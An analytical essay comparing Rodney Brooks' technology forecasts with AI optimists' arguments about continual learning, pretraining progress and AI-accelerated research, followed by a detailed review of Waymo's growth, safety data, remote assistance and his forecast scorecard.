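Continuous updating would change the model's weights as it works. Developers can already train a model further, but new training tends to damage what the network learned before. Companies also normally run the same weights for all their customers, and separate terabyte-sized copies for a million customers would take a million terabytes. Researchers may be able to solve these problems by refining current methods, or they may need a more fundamental idea.

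Optimists agree that something is missing here. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. His example is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't replace his video editor. Sutton also wants systems that never stop learning. The disagreement is mostly about how long this will take.

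Brooks has set the harder test of building an AI system that has an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, in which no day repeats another. He expects this no earlier than 2030. He has said he would need a whole new blog post to explain the test, and until he writes one, it is unclear what would pass.

### Other views of what is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling that had begun around 2020 and returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He thought models generalised far worse than people and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

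LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, wants to build AI around world models. He favours systems that predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, since nobody can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. This changes the architecture and what the network learns to predict, but it still uses ordinary artificial neurons and backpropagation.

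Marcus predicted that work on world models and neuro-symbolic AI would escalate in 2026. He also wrote that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns.

Other researchers think ordinary improvements and more computation are enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, discusses this with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil in the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo expects today's limitations, such as the huge amounts of data models need, to disappear fairly quickly once AI systems do the research.

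### How much came from better methods

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the causes of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

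The table shows these gains alongside six years of growth in computation, at Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold a year. The gains from data and models are assumed to multiply together.

| Source of progress | Over six years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Better models | 3.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Both together | 44 times | 1.9 times |
| More computation | 15,600 times | 5 times |

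A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings, and a 15,600-fold gain is about 14. By this rough estimate, better methods accounted for a little over a quarter of the progress in pretraining, and computation for the rest.

The true share may be higher, because Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and some methods help more as models grow. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient.

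Most of the gain from better methods came from data. According to Patel, the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which is training text that a program generates. Both are new ideas of the lowest grade.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of this large gain came from reinforcement learning, which was a change to the training recipe.

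In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining has not plateaued. This counts against Marcus, and against Brooks' suggestion in January 2025 that making models bigger was probably no longer making them much better.

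The faster rate covers less than a year and only one company's code, and it doesn't show what caused the change. A pseudonymous post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. The post presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the jump needed a good deal of research, as Sutskever would expect, but no new principle.

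### AI systems as a source of ideas

If AI needs new ideas, AI systems might find them. Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument runs as follows:

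1. AI systems are extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, where persistence and combining known ideas pay off.
2. Much AI research is like this, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better without having a theory of why.
3. Improvements in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images too.
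4. Therefore, AI systems that are good only at AI research will soon produce systems that are good at everything.

There is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of it to AI. On that estimate, the pace would have risen by about 20 percent without AI's help.

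The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A faster pace could come from AI running more experiments on people's ideas, without having any ideas of its own.

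Patel uses the transformer to argue that a persistent search can often find important ideas. Before 2017, many researchers had already recognized that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was useful for long passages. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. This is plausible, but inventions tend to look easier in hindsight. The example also concerns only an architecture, and a search through combinations of known parts may never find a new principle.

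The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about mathematics, where he sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that a system without those abilities solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and that AI companies care more about what works than about theory. This reply is strong if AI needs only recipes and architectures, but if Brooks is right that it needs a principle, the abilities Ord doubts it has are the ones that matter.

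Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work is in defining a good measure of progress. Patel answered that loss on unseen text is one such measure, and that another could be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. But GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so a search for lower loss alone would not have favored reasoning models. A broader set of tests would have shown the improvement, but someone would first have had to think of including them. In Epoch AI's experiment, the best agent recovered 15 percent of a published method's gain, which also suggests that finding good recipes is still hard for AI.

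Erdil is more cautious. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability driven by software alone at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree about what would happen if AI systems did all the research on a fixed supply of chips. In a simple model, every doubling in efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, but further improvements also get harder to find:

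time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Here *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2 and one doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next takes about 4.2 months and the one after that takes 3, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months, so progress slows.

Estimates of *r* based on past progress may be too high, because some methods became more valuable only as computation grew, and in this scenario it doesn't grow. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data needed to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That supports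 Kokotajlo's view, but METR was studying a company whose supply of computation was still growing.

Brooks rejects such arguments in general. When a reader suggested in August that generative AI might be shortening technology's long cycles, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". The history he cites is a good reason to doubt a forecast based on excitement. It is a weaker answer to Patel, because people did the research in all of Brooks' examples, and his figure of ten to twenty years measures how long people take.

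## How fast technology spreads, and how Brooks' forecasts have fared

A new idea changes little until it becomes a product that people use. Brooks thinks forecasters routinely underestimate how long this takes after a successful demonstration, which is the last of the seven errors he lists. He made the same point at the start of *My Dated Predictions*, a blog post of January 1, 2018 that put dates on dozens of possible events in self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel. He promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050.

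### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks described four processes that run at very different speeds. He thinks people make bad predictions by jumping from one to another.

Research comes first and usually takes ten to twenty years, though language models took sixty. In a smaller example from Brooks' own career, he and two researchers from Toulouse independently presented the same idea about robot mapping at a 1985 conference in St Louis. A wandering robot gradually loses track of its position, but when it recognises a place it has visited before, it can correct its estimates for the whole trip. Brooks says in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that hundreds of people then spent twenty years making this practical, and that it took thirty years to become useful. Drones, farm robots and his own company's carts now depend on it.

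Hype can build within a year. In mid-2025, Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses. A year later, he had trouble finding an AI advertisement about anything else. Hype also fades, as it did for blockchain and the metaverse.

Deployment at scale means going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks says this typically takes software twenty years or more, and hardware even longer. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Programmers started work on Linux, a free version, in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. His hardware example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed one on a freeway outside Munich, and nearly forty years later such cars are still a tiny share of traffic.

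Reshaping the economy is the slowest process. Brooks says that electricity in homes, commercial air travel and container shipping each took more than fifty years of continuous deployment to do it.

The distinction is useful, but his figures are rough. Microsoft's decision is an odd endpoint for Linux, which was running a large share of the world's web servers long before Microsoft accepted it. Container shipping began in 1956 and had transformed ports and trade well before 2006. His January 2025 scorecard has a better example of slow software. The internet's addressing system was running out of addresses, and engineers planned to replace it over about two years, finishing around 2003. Brooks reports that the old system still carried more than half of the world's internet traffic in 2024.

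### Whether this time is different

A reader suggested to Brooks that these cycles were getting shorter, and that a change that took the car fifty years might now take ten. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and compared the reader to someone who likes to think they are alive at the golden time when Jesus returns.

The comparison explains why someone might want to believe in faster change, which has no bearing on whether it is happening.

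ChatGPT is the obvious test of the twenty-year figure. It was released in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT therefore reached mass adoption, by any ordinary meaning of the term, in less than four years.

Brooks' own reasoning helps explain the speed. He notes that software needs few supply chains if the machines to run it already exist, and ChatGPT's users already had phones and browsers. They could also try it without giving anything up, whereas a company that adopts a new operating system has to replace one that works. The twenty-year figure therefore seems reasonable for software that an organisation must rebuild itself around, but far too long for software that one person can open and use.

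But the number of users is a poor measure of economic change. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week and a programmer who hands over most of a day's work both count as weekly users. If Brooks is right about the fifty years, ChatGPT could reach everyone on Earth while most companies still did roughly what they do now. The clearest exception so far is AI research. METR tentatively credits AI with most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement, though Anthropic is only one company and is unusually willing to use AI.

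AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies because, unlike electricity, it can do some of the work of installing itself. Much of the delay in adopting software comes from rewriting old programs, moving data and training staff, and an AI agent can help with these tasks. It can't as easily settle who is liable for its mistakes or persuade a hospital to change its routines.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Their view matches Brooks' on the slowest of his four processes. But they also call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. Someone can therefore expect the economy to change slowly without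 sharing Brooks' doubts about what language models can do.

### What car makers promised and what Brooks forecast

Self-driving cars are the best test of Brooks' views on deployment, because he and the industry made dated forecasts at about the same time. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions that major executives made by 2017. Brooks reports that by January 2026, eighteen were due and none had come true, even late. Ford, for example, had expected to bring the technology to market in 2021.

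Some of the companies gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxi service in December 2024, after spending $10 billion over nearly a decade.

Brooks made three main forecasts about driverless taxis in 2018. He predicted that a limited service, with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and time of day, would not appear in a major American city before 2021, and that similar services would not cover 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. He also predicted that a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within a restricted area, would not appear before 2032.

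For several years events seemed to support his forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), Brooks describes taking three Cruise rides in one evening in San Francisco. The cars avoided busy streets and made three right turns rather than one difficult left, so the trips took about twice as long as with a human driver. On the last ride, the car stopped in front of construction work and he had to walk into traffic to reach it. Cruise had about 32 cars there and was losing $5 million a day, or more than $150,000 per car. Brooks congratulated the company on getting so far, but thought it was decades away from making a profit.

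### Waymo's growth and safety

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has since done much better. It provided 4 million rides in 2024. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts the current figure at more than half a million a week, which is a rate of about 26 million a year. Waymo operated in three American cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it was in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, or 13 according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

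Waymo is growing fast from a very small base. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day, so they cover that distance in about 43 minutes.

The same data suggest that the cars are much safer than people on city streets. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. It estimates 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, which makes its own rate lower by

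1 − 0.67/3.77 ≈ 0.82

or 82 percent. Crashes with serious injuries were 95 percent rarer.

The human figure is partly an estimate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police and Waymo adjusts for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

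An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. The researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would typically have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The result is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and the researchers had to use their judgement about which crashes to count. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35 percent.

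In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the promise of greater safety from self-driving cars was "not holding up with real data". He was thinking partly of Tesla and of Cruise, one of whose cars had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Judging by the evidence from the same years, his claim was wrong for Waymo.

### The people who help the cars

Brooks' main reservation about Waymo is that its cars depend on human workers. In July 2026 he listed three groups. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at a car's camera images and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. They do not steer, but they can override the car's decisions. Gig workers, who find jobs through an app called Honk, close doors that passengers have left open.

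Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need such help. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that it was reportedly once every mile or two, and a year later that people believed it was every few miles. A commenter in the online discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) had heard from friends that it was more than 100 miles. None of these figures is good evidence, but the difference matters a great deal for the business. If a car averages 15 miles an hour and each request takes half a minute, the number of cars that one fully occupied helper can support is

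(miles between requests ÷ 15) × 60 ÷ 0.5

That is 16 cars at 2 miles between requests, and 800 at 100 miles. Even with 16, Waymo would save most of the cost of drivers, though it also has to pay for cleaning, charging, repairs and expensive sensors.

The calculation assumes that requests are spread out, which they weren't on December 20, 2025, when much of San Francisco lost power. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo's cars could do this, and got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks worries about what would happen in an earthquake, when the phone network might fail and the helpers might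 have to look after themselves.

Brooks also describes an incident unrelated to a disaster. In November 2025, a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside his house, on a steep, narrow street. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past, apparently without detecting the driver behind the truck. Brooks made it back off three times by walking straight at it. He believes a remote worker eventually directed it to turn around.

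### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The order applied only to California, but the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them. Its cars still run on city streets.

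This was the second halt of the year, and Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because a software fault could make them drive into a closed freeway construction zone and keep going, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In July the head of the federal road safety agency wrote to the industry about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones.

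Waymo's safety comparison can't show how serious the freeway problem is, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. The incidents fit Brooks' view that getting a system to work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. They also fit his warning about inferring competence from performance, because a person who crashed as rarely as Waymo's cars do would almost certainly know not to drive into a closed road.

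### How the scorecard works

Brooks attaches one of three labels to each forecast. NET, for "no earlier than", means the event will not happen before the stated year, and BY means it will happen by then. NIML, for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. If *T* is the year in which the event happens and *Y* is the year he gave, then

NET *Y* is right if *T* ≥ *Y*

BY *Y* is right if *T* ≤ *Y*

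If the event never happens, every NET forecast about it is right and every BY forecast is wrong. Someone who predicted in 2018 that no hotel would open on Mars before 2025 would have been right without knowing anything about Mars.

Brooks predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area, to reserve it for driverless cars, no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. As far as he knows, no city has seriously considered this, except perhaps Singapore. He therefore counts "no earlier than 2027" as right and says "by 2031" is in grave danger of being wrong.

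A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast deserves credit if well-informed people expected the event sooner. Brooks' best example is electric cars. In 2018 he wrote that they would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* called several of his space forecasts accurate because their dates had passed. They were accurate, but that does not show that they were difficult to make.

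Brooks partly addresses this by recolouring his forecasts. He marks right forecasts green, those that were too pessimistic red, and those that were too optimistic blue, and he can change a "no earlier than" (NET) forecast from green to blue if the event still hasn't happened years later. He forecast that a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, then changed this to blue because nobody seemed to be working on one. By January 2023 he had 14 green forecasts and one red.

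He also gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which forecasts he was nearly sure of. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who was 95 percent sure and turned out to be right scores 0.0025, while one who was 60 percent sure scores 0.16. If both were wrong, they would score about 0.90 and 0.36. Brooks' colours treat the two forecasters alike.

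### The forecasts so far

The table gives Brooks' main AI and robotics forecasts from 2018, with his verdict and one that an outsider might reach.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks' verdict | Another reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited driverless taxi service in a major US city | NET 2021 | Right | Close, as Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area | NET 2032 | Not what companies had promised | Too pessimistic by about eight years |
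| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right (scored early) | Probably right, but still open |
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Depends on whether language models are beyond deep learning |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Chatbots that save notes partly meet it |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, product NET 2030 | Right about the laboratory | Right if small four-legged robots don't count |
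| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right (scored early) | Almost certainly right |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Right (scored early) | Very likely right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | Open |

Brooks says his main fault has been optimism. He expected governments to fund research on robots for elder care once they saw how few carers there would be, but they mostly haven't. He also believed people would buy ordinary cars that could double as driverless taxis, and now says he "got suckered" by the hype of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

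Brooks also admits he was very surprised by how quickly Falcon 9 launches increased. SpaceX had launched the rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He had made no forecast about this, so it doesn't count against his score, but it shows that complex hardware can sometimes spread much faster than he expects.

### Achievements that differ from the promise

In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers things that seem to have happened much earlier than he forecast but that he thinks fall short of what people expected.

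One of Brooks' examples, the flying car, is easy to accept. In 2018 the term meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. Companies now use it for electric helicopters without wheels, and none of these was in commercial service as of July 2026.

Waymo is the difficult case. Brooks wrote that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest, but that it relies on remote helpers and does not always drop him where he wants. He set the condition about remote help in January 2019, before Waymo had a public service without drivers, when he wrote that a driverless taxi could have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely".

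But the remote staff advise the cars rather than operate them. Brooks could also have used engineers' standard scale of automation, on which a Level 4 vehicle can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. IIHS classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4. Brooks agrees that they look like Level 4 from outside but says they fall somewhat short of it. His 2032 forecast failed in 2024 by the ordinary test of whether a passenger can hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

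A commenter in the January 2025 discussion complained that the standard was so broad and ambiguous that Waymo could probably never meet it. This is slightly unfair, because a service that never needed remote help would meet it. But the commenter is right that Brooks has not said how little help would be enough. Few people would deny that a car drove itself if it needed a person's help once in 10,000 miles.

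The category also applies only when something appears earlier than Brooks forecast, and he can use it to record the miss as something less than an error. When something fails to appear, he may mark his forecast as too optimistic. Another commenter suggested putting the forecasts on an independent site such as Metaculus, where somebody else would decide what had happened. That would remove most of this problem.

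His newer forecasts will be even harder to judge. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, even if it improves markedly.

### Scoring forecasts before they are due

In July 2026 Brooks decided to drop the long tables from his yearly reviews, and he scored early seven forecasts with dates from 2026 to 2028. Six were "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts, and he counted all of them as right. The seventh included a BY date of 2026 for weekly suborbital tourist flights, which he conceded had been too optimistic.

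Most of these early verdicts are unlikely to change. Electric cars can't triple their share of American sales in a few months, and robots won't be helping elderly people out of bed across the country by the end of 2027, because nobody has demonstrated one that can.

The verdict on driverless taxis in 50 cities is less certain. Brooks made his forecast easier to disprove by agreeing to count services with remote helpers. He then reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027, which he could not see happening. But Waymo roughly tripled in 2026, reaching 13 or 15 areas by November, so it now needs to grow only three- or fourfold to reach 50. The total also depends on whether neighboring cities are counted separately, because Mesa and Chandler, both near Phoenix, are each among the 100 biggest cities.

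Brooks will probably still be right, since the freeway suspension may slow Waymo and some of the remaining cities get heavy snow. But within four months, the arithmetic he gave for calling the result 18 months early no longer held.

### Compared with the optimists

Brooks' forecasts about physical machines have been far more accurate than those of the people selling them. In early 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis by 2020, and Brooks counted none at the start of 2023. By his count, 2024 was the eleventh year in a row that Musk promised full self-driving for the following year. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Brooks replied in 2025 that hospitals needed more radiologists than ever, although they do use the software.

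However, beating these forecasts is a modest achievement, because Brooks chose which ones to put on his chart, and executives who are raising money have a reason to name early dates. Brooks' own forecasts were not always closer, either. If Waymo's San Francisco service counts, it achieved roughly what Ford had promised, about three years after Ford's date but eight years before Brooks thought it possible.

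His record is also weak evidence about software, where AI has advanced fastest. The 2018 list has no forecast for when a program would write working code, pass professional exams or prove a new theorem. Forecasters with no commercial stake in AI were too cautious about some of these, as they were about the MMLU exam questions. Brooks' success with robots and cars is a good reason to take his dates for them seriously, but it doesn't show how well he would have forecast progress in mathematics.

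Outside commentators have tended to present Brooks as a corrective to hype. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* introduced him as the person to put both in perspective, and said that sceptics of robotaxis had been vindicated when the authorities ordered some of them off the streets. It also quoted his warning that "yet another AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Almost three years later, Waymo has many times more passengers than it did then, and AI companies spend far more on computing. Brooks wrote only that a winter might be coming and gave no date, so his scorecard does not list the warning as an error.
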